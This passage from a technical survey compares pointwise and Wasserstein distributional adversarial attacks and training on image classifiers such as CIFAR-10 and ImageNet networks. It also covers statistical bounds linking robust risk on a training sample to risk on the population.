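Here $g$ is the gradient's dual norm for that image, and $G=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$ is the root mean square of $g$ over all images. At $p=2$ the change to one image depends on the gradients of all the others through $G$, so the attack must process the whole data set, or estimate $G$ from a batch, before computing how far to move any image.

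## Measured differences in neural networks

Researchers compare the two adversaries by attacking trained neural networks. They report robust accuracy, which is one minus the worst-case misclassification probability. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. Labels stay fixed in all the experiments below.

### Early experiments on MNIST

In 2017 Staib and Jegelka trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits against distributional adversaries with ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm and $p$ equal to 2, 3, 4 or 7. Their algorithm stores a separate budget $\varepsilon_i$ for each training image, starting at 0.1. At each step it draws a batch $S$ of images and lets the adversary choose new positions $\tilde x_i$ subject to

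$$\sum_{i\in S}\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_\infty^p\ \le\ \sum_{i\in S}\varepsilon_i^p.$$

The distance each image moves then becomes its stored budget. Over many batches, budget can shift from images where the loss rises slowly to images where it rises quickly.

As $p$ grew, the stored budgets clustered around 0.1, the budget every image has under the pointwise adversary. This agrees with the first-order expansion, in which the distances become equal as $p$ grows. The test errors also approached those of a network trained with the fast gradient sign method.

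Staib and Jegelka then compared several training methods by attacking each network with 15 steps of an iterated fast gradient sign method, a pointwise attack whose radius they varied from 0 to 0.2. The network trained without an adversary did worst. Training against the 2-Wasserstein adversary worked better with several steps per batch than with one, and the version with several steps also beat the fixed-penalty method of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. Ordinary adversarial training with an iterated attack did best, including when they measured the test perturbations in the Euclidean norm.

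They suggest that their algorithm may have stopped short of the optimum, or that training may have allowed a higher loss under the pointwise attack to limit the loss under the stronger adversary. There is some evidence for incomplete optimisation, because the one-step version became unstable with small batches and then did poorly even on unaltered digits. The trade-off would arise even with perfect optimisation, at least on the training sample, since no parameters can have a lower pointwise adversarial risk on that sample than those that minimise it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether training at $p=2$ helped against a 2-Wasserstein adversary, because every test attack was pointwise.

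### A gradient attack with a shared budget

Bai and colleagues noticed this gap in the literature: papers that used distributional adversaries to motivate their training methods still tested the resulting networks with pointwise attacks. In 2023 they extended projected gradient descent to the shared budget. With the maximum norm and $p=2$, each step first moves every test image to

$$\tilde x_i = x_i^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x_i^t,y_i)\big)\,\frac{g_i}{G},$$

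where α is the step size and, as in the first-order formula, $g_i$ is the image's gradient norm and $G$ is the root mean square of these norms over the test set.

The attack then projects the images back into the Wasserstein ball. Let $d$ be the root mean square of the distances $\|\tilde x_i-x_i^0\|_\infty$ from the original images. If $d$ exceeds ε, the projection shrinks all displacements by the same factor:

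$$x_i^{t+1}=x_i^0+\frac{\varepsilon}{d}\,(\tilde x_i-x_i^0).$$

At $p=\infty$ the factor $g_i/G$ disappears and each image has its own limit, which gives ordinary projected gradient descent. An exact projection at $p=2$ would first require finding the matching between moved and original images with the smallest total squared distance. Bai and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they always match each image with its own perturbed version. This can overestimate the Wasserstein distance but never underestimate it, so the attacked distribution stays in the ball.

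The choice of loss matters more under a shared budget than under separate ones. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image has crossed the decision boundary, so an attack that maximises it spends budget on images that the network already gets wrong. A pointwise adversary loses nothing by this, but an adversary with a shared budget could have used the same distance elsewhere. Bai and colleagues therefore use a rectified loss. Let $s_y$ be the network's score for the correct label and $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge s_{(3)}$ its three highest scores. The loss is

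$$\ell=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{s_y-s_{(2)}}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}} & \text{if } s_y=s_{(1)},\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rectified ratio rises to 0 as a correctly classified image approaches the boundary and stays at 0 beyond it. A misclassified image therefore has zero gradient, and the attack does not push it further. Without the rectification, the ratio keeps rising beyond the boundary.

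The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks. The results for the pointwise adversary come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The table gives average accuracies.

| Norm and radius | $p=\infty$, AutoAttack | $p=2$, cross-entropy | $p=2$, unrectified ratio | $p=2$, rectified ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
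| Maximum norm, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean norm, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

At equal radius, robust accuracy at $p=2$ can't be higher than at $p=\infty$, because the 2-Wasserstein ball is larger. The 79.00% in the first row is therefore high because the attack was weak, not because the network is robust. With the rectified loss, accuracy is 12 points below the pointwise figure in the maximum norm and 14 points below the pointwise figure in the Euclidean norm.

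### Searching for the nearest errors

Le and colleagues lower these bounds further with their two-stage attack, which first collects candidate destinations and then allocates mass by a linear program. To look for an error near each correctly classified image, they take the highest-scoring wrong labels (three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet) and follow a separate path for each. A path has up to 16 steps of length ε/4, each in the direction that most quickly raises the wrong label's score relative to the correct one.

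When a path first reaches an error, the search has one correctly classified point and one misclassified point, one step apart. It halves the interval between them eight times, keeping one point on each side of the boundary. The closest error over all paths becomes the image's candidate destination. The linear program maximises the misclassification rate directly because surrogate losses such as cross-entropy can rank networks differently, as Le and colleagues prove.

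The same linear program can use destinations from other attacks. Le and colleagues collect each attack's outputs at radii ε and 4ε, then bisect between each successful output and the original image. At $p=1$ and $p=2$, bisection lowers average accuracy by 3 to 20 points, depending on the attack and the data set. At $p=\infty$, it makes almost no difference for most attacks, because an adversary that has already succeeded within ε gains nothing from a shorter move.

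For each data set, they applied six attacks to one ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The next table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks, with perturbations measured in the maximum norm.

| Data set | Radius ε | Unaltered images | $p=\infty$ | $p=2$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
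| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

AutoAttack gives all three figures at $p=\infty$, and the search for nearest errors gives all three at $p=2$. AutoAttack looks for any error inside a fixed ball, not necessarily a close one. Even with bisection and the linear program, it only lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 34.96% at $p=2$, and it took 104 minutes, compared with 4 for the search for nearest errors.

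Bai and colleagues had tested the same CIFAR-10 network, so a comparison shows how much the measured difference depends on the attack. All four results below are for $p=2$ and ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein gradient attack, as run by Bai and colleagues | 46.58% |
| Wasserstein gradient attack, as run by Le and colleagues | 46.71% |
| The same attack with bisection and the linear program | 31.42% |
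| Search for nearest errors with the linear program | 25.19% |

In 2023 the shared budget seemed to lower this network's accuracy by 9 points more than the pointwise adversary did. With the newer attack, the difference is 30 points. The gradient attack wastes budget on images it moves without causing an error and on images it moves well past the boundary. The linear program leaves images unchanged where the attack failed and uses the bisected points for the others. It can also choose from the outputs at radius 4ε.

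Le and colleagues repeated the tests at $p=2$ and $p=1$ on 18 networks, without AutoAttack. The averages below are for the attack that did best in each case.

| Data set | Networks | $p=2$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 29.52% | 17.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 9.08% | 2.43% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 17.71% | 8.84% |

One of the CIFAR-10 networks, a 2016 wide residual network, has zero accuracy at both orders. Without it, the CIFAR-10 averages would be 32.8% and 20.0%.

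In their results for individual networks, accuracy under attack is much lower at $p=2$ than at $p=\infty$ on all three data sets. At $p=\infty$, the strongest attack that they ran on all 18 networks is a minimum-margin attack, which is designed to lower the correct label's score below the highest score among the other labels. Under this attack, average accuracy is 37.3% for the CIFAR-100 networks and 45.2% for the ImageNet networks, each about 28 points higher than at $p=2$. For the six CIFAR-10 networks published in 2023 and 2024, the average falls from 69.6% at $p=\infty$ to 38.5% at $p=2$.

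### Equal radii allow unequal changes

Both adversaries have the same radius in these comparisons, but at $p=2$ that radius limits only the root mean square change. The pointwise adversary can already use any plan that moves no image farther than ε, so the 2-Wasserstein adversary can do better only by moving some images farther than ε.

Le and colleagues attack the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the same candidates at every order $p$. With the candidates from their own search, the published accuracy at $p=\infty$ is 58.54%, so 41.46% of the images are either misclassified from the start or have a candidate within 8/255. At $p=2$ the network misclassifies 74.81% of the images under attack, so about 33% of all images must have moved farther than 8/255.

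The budget also tells us roughly how far they moved. In units of 1/255, the mean squared distance over all images is at most $8^2=64$. If the images that moved beyond 8 used the whole budget, their root mean square distance would be

$$\sqrt{64/0.3335}\approx13.9.$$

But the adversary also has to pay for the nearer errors. The network gets 15.41% of the images wrong without any attack, so the other 26.05% of the images with errors within reach had to move, by at most 8 each. They use at most $0.2605\times64\approx16.7$ of the budget, which leaves at least 47.3 for the rest. The adversary does spend the whole budget, because the results at $p=1$ show that it had candidates left. The images that moved beyond ε therefore have a root mean square distance of at least

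$$\sqrt{47.3/0.3335}\approx11.9,$$

or about one and a half times ε.

In the knapsack solution, the adversary changes exactly the images whose candidates lie within some cutoff $R$, apart from at most one split image. A pointwise adversary with radius $R$ and the same candidates would reduce accuracy to almost the same level. $R$ is at least about 12/255 and can't exceed the search limit of 32/255. The 25.19% is therefore also an accuracy under pointwise attack, but at a radius at least one and a half times the stated one.

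The gap between 55.54% and 25.19% thus combines two effects. The adversary uses less of its budget on images that are close to an error or out of reach, and it uses the rest to make larger changes to other images. The larger changes may matter in themselves, because a change of 32/255 is over 12% of a pixel's range, compared with about 3% for 8/255, and at that size it is less safe to assume that the correct label stays the same and that a person would not notice.

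One could instead compare the radii at which the two adversaries do equal damage. In the 2023 results for this network, accuracy under the 2-Wasserstein attack ($p=2$) was 64.73% at a radius of 4/255 and 46.58% at 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack's pointwise attack at 8/255 was 55.54%. By linear interpolation, the 2-Wasserstein attack reaches that accuracy at a radius of about 6/255. A stronger attack at $p=2$ would reach it at a smaller radius.

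### Comparing networks

Networks with similar pointwise accuracy can differ in accuracy under a shared budget. Bai and colleagues tested two large networks of the same architecture. Their accuracies were 66.11% and 66.58% under the pointwise constraint ($p=\infty$, ε = 8/255), but 59.34% and 47.97% under the shared budget ($p=2$).

The ranking of two networks can even reverse. The CIFAR-10 networks that Le and colleagues tested include two of equal size, one trained by Cui and co-authors and the other by Xu and co-authors. The last column below shows how well the search for nearest errors performs when the adversary is pointwise.

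| Network | $p=\infty$, minimum-margin attack | $p=2$, search for nearest errors | $p=\infty$, search for nearest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | 67.84% | 35.17% | 70.09% |
| Xu | 65.84% | 40.76% | 72.13% |

Cui's network looks more robust against the pointwise adversary, and Xu's against the 2-Wasserstein adversary. But all these figures are upper bounds, which may be looser for one network than for the other. At $p=\infty$, the search misses the minimum-margin result by 6.3 points on Xu's network and 2.3 on Cui's. If the search also fails to find more of the nearby errors on Xu's network at $p=2$, part of that network's apparent lead comes from the search being less effective on it.

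The same problem affects the gap between orders, since the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound. If AutoAttack is nearly exact at $p=\infty$, the true gap for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 is at least about 30 points. Better attacks at $p=2$ would widen the measured gap, while better attacks at $p=\infty$ would narrow it. Proving the gap would require a lower bound on robust accuracy at $p=\infty$, which attacks can't provide.

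### Fine-tuning against the shared budget

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make existing networks more robust at $p=2$ with brief further training. They started from five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted pointwise attacks. The original TRADES network and one by Chen and Lee had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. The other three, from groups led by Gowal, Cui and Wang, had also been trained on external or synthetic images.

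TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed copy. Bai and colleagues keep this objective but let a 2-Wasserstein adversary with ε = 8/255 choose the perturbations. The adversary maximises the rectified loss, but the network trains on cross-entropy because the rectified loss is flat on misclassified images, so the network could not learn from them.

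The root mean square gradient norm $G$ changes whenever the network does, so the method re-estimates it for every batch using a random 10% of the training set. A batch with root mean square gradient norm $G_B$ gets the radius $\varepsilon G_B/G$, so batches with steeper losses receive more of the budget.

Training lasted at most 20 epochs and used only original CIFAR-10 images. Bai and colleagues tried several settings, including retraining just the last layer, and reported the best result for each network. The table shows accuracy under 20-step attacks before and after fine-tuning.

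| Network | Unaltered images | $p=\infty$ | $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| Wang | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

For all five networks, accuracy at $p=2$ rose by 1 to 10 points and accuracy on unaltered images fell. Pointwise accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three, although the abstract describes the method as "maintaining original levels of pointwise robustness". Bai and colleagues link the losses to the smaller data set used for fine-tuning, and suggest that training from scratch against both adversaries at once might avoid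 them.

The experiments do not test 20 more epochs of training against the pointwise adversary, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement in the TRADES and Chen–Lee networks comes from the shared budget and how much from extra training.

The gains at $p=2$ were also measured with a fairly weak attack, of the same kind as the one used in training. Before fine-tuning, the Cui and Wang networks had accuracies of 53.16% and 52.14% under this attack, but only 35.17% and 34.73% under the search by Le and colleagues. Le and colleagues tested only the original versions, so it is unknown how much of the 4 to 5 points gained by fine-tuning would remain under their attack.

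## From the training sample to the population

Adversarial training minimises the adversarial risk on a sample, but the user of a model cares about its risk on the population. The equality between adversarial risk and worst-case risk over the Wasserstein ball holds for each distribution separately, so it does not relate the sample to the population. A common argument for distributionally robust optimization is that the robust training loss is an upper bound on the population loss if the Wasserstein ball around the sample contains the population distribution. For $p=\infty$, however, a ball of any useful radius often does not contain it, however large the sample.

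### The containment argument

Staib and Jegelka obtain a robust version of the bound from the triangle inequality. Suppose that $W_p(P_n,P)\le\varepsilon_1$, where $P_n$ is the sample and $P$ the population. Any distribution within $\varepsilon_2$ of $P$ is then within $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ of $P_n$, so

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon_2}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(P_n,Q)\le\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

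The left-hand side is at least the population adversarial risk at radius $\varepsilon_2$, so a low robust training loss at radius $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ guarantees a low population adversarial risk at radius $\varepsilon_2$. At $p=\infty$ both sides are adversarial risks. The inequality holds for all parameters θ at once, including those chosen by training on the sample, and it has no term for network size.

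The guarantee depends on $\varepsilon_1$ being small. Staib and Jegelka argue that $W_p(P_n,P)$ falls below any given radius for large enough $n$ "by weak convergence", which is correct for finite $p$ and bounded inputs. But Jylhä and Rajala (2015) note in *L^∞ estimates in optimal mass transportation* that, in a space with more than one point, weak convergence does not imply convergence in $W_\infty$.

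### Two clusters with a gap between them

Suppose half the population lies in one cluster and half in another, a distance $g$ away, and a sample of 100 splits 47 to 53 between them. Any coupling of the sample with the population must move at least 3% of the mass across the gap, so $W_\infty(P_n,P)\ge g$.

A larger sample makes an exact match less likely. About 8% of samples of size 100 split exactly evenly, but only 0.8% of samples of size 10,000 do, and a sample with an odd number of points never does. The surplus shrinks as a share of the sample, which reduces $W_p$ for finite $p$, but $W_\infty$ does not depend on how much mass has to cross the gap. The table shows the distances when each cluster is a single point and the gap is 1.

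| Split of the sample | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_{10}$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 to 53 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 4,950 to 5,050 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 499,500 to 500,500 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 1 |

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) uses the same surplus to bound the Wasserstein distance from below for any population with two separated parts. In *On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2018) give the example of a density equal to 3/2 on the outer thirds of the unit interval and zero on the middle third. Unless exactly half the sample falls in each outer third, $W_\infty$ between the sample and the population is at least 1/3.

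Without a gap, the same surplus produces only a small infinity-Wasserstein distance. Suppose one distribution is uniform on $[0,1]$ and another spreads 47% of its mass evenly over the left half and 53% evenly over the right. Shifting all the mass slightly turns the first into the second, and no part has to move more than 0.03.

For distributions with compact support, Jylhä and Rajala show that $W_\infty(P_n,P)$ tends to zero if and only if three conditions hold: $W_p(P_n,P)$ tends to zero for some finite $p$, the support of $P_n$ converges to the support of $P$, and the masses of any separated parts eventually match exactly. If the population's support is connected, the third condition is unnecessary. If the population's support is unbounded, as for a Gaussian, $W_\infty$ between the population and any finite sample is infinite.

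One could still choose a radius large enough for the ball to contain the population. In the example with two points, the infinity-Wasserstein ball needs a radius of 1, which lets the adversary move all the mass of one cluster to the other. A 1-Wasserstein ball needs a radius of only 0.03, which lets the adversary move 3% of the mass across.

At smaller radii the claimed bound can be false. Suppose a classifier gets everything wrong in the cluster with 47 sample points and everything right in the other, and the adversary cannot move points across the gap. The adversarial risk is then 47% on the sample and 50% on the population. The difference is only three percentage points, so a small correction might be enough.

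### Mismatched class frequencies

A label-preserving cost makes the distance between points with different labels infinite. If 31% of the sample are cats but 30% of the population are, every coupling changes some labels, so $W_p(P_n,P)$ is infinite for every $p \in [1,\infty]$. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) accordingly defines the transport cost as infinite whenever the masses of a class differ. Staib and Jegelka's argument avoids this problem only if we take the cost in their appendix literally, since that cost ignores labels.

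One repair is to compare the sample and the population within each class. Let $w_k$ be the share of class $k$ in the population and $\hat w_k$ its share in the sample. Suppose that within every class the inputs in the sample are within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon_1$ of those in the population, and that the loss lies between 0 and $B$. Applying the containment argument to each class and then correcting the weights gives

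$$R_{\varepsilon_2}(P)\ \le\ \sum_k w_k R_{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}(P_n^k)\ \le\ R_{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}(P_n)+B\sum_k\max(0,\,w_k-\hat w_k),$$

where $P_n^k$ is the part of the sample in class $k$, rescaled to total mass 1. For a random sample of 50,000 from ten equally common classes, the last sum is about 0.005 on average. If the true class proportions are known, one can weight the training examples to match them and drop this term.

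The bound also holds if the groups are clusters within a class. In the example above, the correction adds $0.03B$, the amount by which the uncorrected bound failed. The training algorithm does not need the clusters as input, because they appear only in the proof.

Another fix is to set the distance between different labels to a finite value $\kappa$. With $p=1$, a 3% mismatch adds at most $0.03(\kappa + d)$, where $d$ is the largest distance between the paired inputs. This does not help at $p=\infty$, because a $\kappa$ small enough to permit any label change lets the adversary relabel every example.

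### How fast samples approach the population

Even without gaps or mismatched classes, the population may be far from the sample. In one dimension, Liu, Liu and Lu show that if the density on $(0,1)$ is at least λ everywhere, then

$$\Pr\big(W_\infty(P_n,P)\ge t/\lambda\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

On the line, $W_\infty$ is the largest difference between corresponding quantiles of the two distributions. If the density is at least λ, an error of $t$ in the cumulative probabilities shifts the quantiles by at most $t/\lambda$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in the cumulative probabilities, so with λ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, $W_\infty$ is at most 0.027 with 95% probability. If the density is bounded above but falls to zero at some point as the $k$th power of the distance from that point, the bound weakens to order $((\log n)/n)^{1/(2(k+1))}$, which is roughly $n^{-1/4}$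 for $k=1$.

For higher dimensions, García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, assume a bounded, connected domain whose boundary is not too irregular, and a density between two positive constants. Their upper bounds hold with high probability and have the best possible dependence on $n$. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, treat finite $p$ and assume only that enough moments are finite. They bound the mean of $W_p^p$, and the table gives the resulting bounds for $W_p$.

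| Distance | Dimension $d$ | Main condition on the population | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_\infty$ | 1 | Density on an interval, bounded away from zero | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| $W_\infty$ | 2 | Connected domain, density bounded above and away from zero | $(\log n)^{3/4}\,n^{-1/2}$ |
| $W_\infty$ | 3 or more | Connected domain, density bounded above and away from zero | $((\log n)/n)^{1/d}$ |
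| $W_p$ | More than $2p$ | Enough finite moments | $n^{-1/d}$ |
| $W_p$ | Less than $2p$ | Enough finite moments | $n^{-1/(2p)}$ |

The last row allows for separated clusters. With two clusters, the surplus is of order $n^{-1/2}$, and its $p$th root is of order $n^{-1/(2p)}$. The exponent tends to zero as $p$ grows, so in the limit $p = \infty$ the distance does not shrink as $n$ increases.

In high dimensions, the $W_\infty$ and $W_p$ distances shrink at nearly the same slow rate as the sample grows. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) gives a rate of exactly $n^{-1/d}$ for $W_1$ and a $d$-dimensional distribution, so halving the distance takes $2^d$ times as many examples. The relevant dimension for images is smaller than the number of pixels, because natural images occupy a small part of pixel space. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation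 in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes estimates of about 13 for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet. At 26 dimensions, halving the distance takes about 67 million times as many examples.

A volume argument gives lower bounds on the distances between the sample and the population. Let the population be uniform on a 26-dimensional cube with side 1, and measure distance in the maximum norm. The balls of radius $r$ around $n$ sample points have a total volume of at most $n(2r)^{26}$. If this is below 1, the balls miss part of the population, and some mass has to move more than $r$. With 50,000 examples, the number in the CIFAR-10 training set, $W_\infty$ is therefore at least 0.33 for every possible sample, over ten times the usual attack radius of 8/255. Bringing this lower bound down to 8/255 would take more than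 $10^{31}$ examples. If $r$ is instead chosen so that the balls cover at most half the cube, at least half the mass has to move more than $r$, so $W_1$ is at least 0.16 with 50,000 examples.

Real images aren't uniform on a cube, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they suggest that a ball whose radius is chosen to match an attack on single images is much too small to contain the population distribution, for any order $p$.

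### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often do much worse on new images than on the training set. Robust overfitting is the stage of training when the adversarial loss keeps falling on the training set but rises on test data. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 52.91% and ended at 45.16%. The decline typically began shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate. They credit Rice and co-authors (2020) with drawing attention to the problem and finding that ordinary regularization and data augmentation did no better than stopping training early.

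This is consistent with the triangle-inequality argument, which requires a larger radius in training than in testing. Here the two radii were equal, so the argument would apply only if $\varepsilon_1$ were zero.

A flexible enough learner can reach zero adversarial risk on the sample without learning much about the population. If training examples from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier can assign each example's label to every point in the ε-ball around that example. Its adversarial zero-one risk on the training set is then zero, whatever it predicts elsewhere.

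In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) reject the remedy of training with a larger ε. They argue that the infinity-Wasserstein ball does not account for uncertainty about labels, and that the radii needed for useful guarantees are typically too large.

### Adding a budget for sampling error

Liu and colleagues instead enlarge the set of distributions with a second budget. The adversary first chooses a distribution $Q$ with $W_p(P_n,Q)\le\varepsilon$, and then any $Q'$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q')\le\gamma$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the mean, under $Q$, of the logarithm of the density of $Q$ divided by that of $Q'$. It depends on the probabilities at each point but not on the distance between points, so it can account for a surplus in one cluster without transporting mass across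 the gap. Changing a 47–53 split to an even one requires a $\gamma$ of only 0.0018.

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value used in most of the experiments, the adversary has much more freedom than that. It can multiply all of $Q$ by $e^{-0.1}$ and put the remaining 9.5% of the mass on any labelled example, even one far from the data.

Their robustness theorem has the same form as the triangle-inequality argument. To bound the population's adversarial risk at radius ε, one trains at radius ε + σ with a KL budget of γ. The bound holds for all parameters at once with probability at least

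$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m},\qquad \delta=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\operatorname{diam}+1}\Big)^p,$$

where diam is the largest distance between two possible examples, and $m$ is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible examples. The probability is positive only if $\gamma n>m\log(4/\delta)$.

Liu and colleagues argue that this condition is realistic because images have a low intrinsic dimension, but their own settings don't come close to meeting it. If we ignore labels, so that the diameter is 1 in the maximum norm, then $n=50{,}000$, γ = 0.1, $p=1$ and a generous σ of 8/255 give a δ of 4/255 and require $m$ to be below about 900. Every possible image would then have to lie within 4/255 of one of about 900 images. Covering a 26-dimensional cube this way takes about $10^{39}$ balls. The theorem therefore does not explain the results of the experiments.

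The training algorithm also uses a smaller set of distributions than the theorem does. It perturbs the examples in a batch and then, within the KL budget, gives more weight to those with a high loss, but it never adds mass at new points. The next table shows accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step attack with ε = 8/255. UDR is an earlier method based on Wasserstein DRO, in which the adversary can leave the ε-ball for an extra penalty. HR is an earlier method that also includes a KL budget.

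| Training method | Unaltered images | Best during training | After the last epoch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% | 7.75 |
| UDR | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% | 6.63 |
| HR | 83.95% | 51.23% | 47.32% | 3.90 |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% | 3.36 |

UDR overfits almost as much as adversarial training, so replacing the pointwise adversary with a distributional one hardly reduces overfitting here. Adding the KL budget roughly halves the drop from peak to final accuracy. But the best network from ordinary adversarial training is one point more accurate under attack than the best from the new method. A larger network, WideResNet28-10, shows the same pattern. The new method's final accuracy is higher (51.26% compared with 48.81%), but its peak is lower (53.87% compared with 55.64%). The method is therefore most useful when training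 cannot be stopped at the right time. The peak accuracies somewhat overstate the benefit of early stopping, because they are the highest values on the test set.

Raising γ to 0.2 reduced overfitting further, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 80.4%. Liu and colleagues also attacked their networks at radii of 6/255 and 4/255 to test the prediction that training at a larger radius than the attack's improves generalization. The results support the prediction only weakly. Their method did best at both radii, but under AutoAttack its lead over adversarial training shrank from 2.4 points at 8/255 to 0.6 at 4/255.

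### Intersecting two balls

Selvi and colleagues study logistic regression, for which they can solve the combined problem of attacks and sampling error exactly. Their adversary chooses a distribution in a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the sample and then moves every input by up to ε. The loss after an attack on an example with margin $m$ is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*}\big),$$

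which is convex and Lipschitz, so the formula for linear classifiers at $p=1$ applies. If labels cannot change and both distances use the same norm, the robust risk is the adversarial risk on the sample plus $\rho\|\beta\|_*$. The ball therefore adds an ordinary penalty on the weights to adversarial training. A finite label cost gives the adversary the further option of flipping a label, and the problem remains convex.

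Fournier and Guillin's bounds imply that the ball contains the population with high probability if its radius ρ is of order $n^{-1/d}$, which is large when there are many features. Selvi and colleagues therefore place a second ball around an auxiliary data set, such as synthetic data or data from a related source, and require the adversary to choose a distribution that lies in both balls. The intersection is smaller than either ball, but it still contains the population if both balls do. The second radius must cover the distance between the two underlying populations as well as sampling error, so it doesn't shrink to zero as the data sets grow. For this reason, Selvi and colleagues recommend the method only for small samples.

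Finding the worst distribution in the intersection is NP-hard even if each data set contains a single point, so the method uses a convex approximation. The experiments used ten standard data sets and Euclidean attacks of size 0.05, with 15% of each data set for training and another 45% for fitting a generator of synthetic data. The intersection gave the lowest mean test error on all ten, followed by the single ball. Adversarial training on the sample alone did worse, and ordinary logistic regression did worst.

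The comparison between adversarial training and the single ball is cleaner because both use only the training sample, while the intersection uses more data. That comparison supports adding a 1-Wasserstein ball, at least for linear models. It does not support the containment argument, because Selvi and colleagues used cross-validation to choose radii that gave a low error, not radii that made the ball contain the population.

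### Guarantees that do not need containment

For a fixed classifier, the adversarial risk on a sample is an average of $n$ independent worst-case losses, so it converges to the population value like any other average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the adversarial error on 10,000 test images is within 1.4 percentage points of the population value with 95% probability, regardless of the dimension or how the population is clustered. This assumes that one can compute the worst case for each image, but an attack gives only a lower bound on the error.

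The trained classifier depends on the training sample, so a guarantee based on the training loss must cover all the classifiers that training could have chosen. Khim and Loh do this in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* by replacing each classifier's score with a transformed function whose ordinary risk is at least the classifier's adversarial risk, then applying standard learning theory to the transformed functions. The main quantity is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well some function in the class can match random signs assigned to the examples.

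For linear classifiers, the calculation is short. Suppose that inputs have Euclidean length at most $r$, weights satisfy $\|\beta\|_2\le b$ and $\|\beta\|_*\le b_*$, and the loss is an $L$-Lipschitz, non-increasing function of the margin with values between 0 and $B$. The adversary lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, which adds at most $\varepsilon b_*/\sqrt n$ to the Rademacher complexity of the margins. With probability at least $1-\eta$, all such β satisfy

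$$R_\varepsilon(P)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(P_n)+\frac{2L}{\sqrt n}\big(br+\varepsilon b_*\big)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

The radius is the same on both sides. The error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ in every dimension, although dimension can still affect the size of the error through $b_*$. With the maximum norm, $\|\beta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights, which for 784 pixels can be up to 28 times the Euclidean norm.

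Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, extend this kind of result to many transport costs. Their theorem covers finite-$p$ Wasserstein balls, the pointwise adversary, and softer versions that can leave the ε-ball at a cost. Let $V(P)$ be the lowest robust risk that any permitted θ achieves on $P$. If the losses are between 0 and $B$ and uniformly Lipschitz in the input, then for every $t>0$

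$$\Pr\big(V(P)-V(P_n)\ge 2D_n+t\big)\ \le\ e^{-2nt^2/B^2},$$

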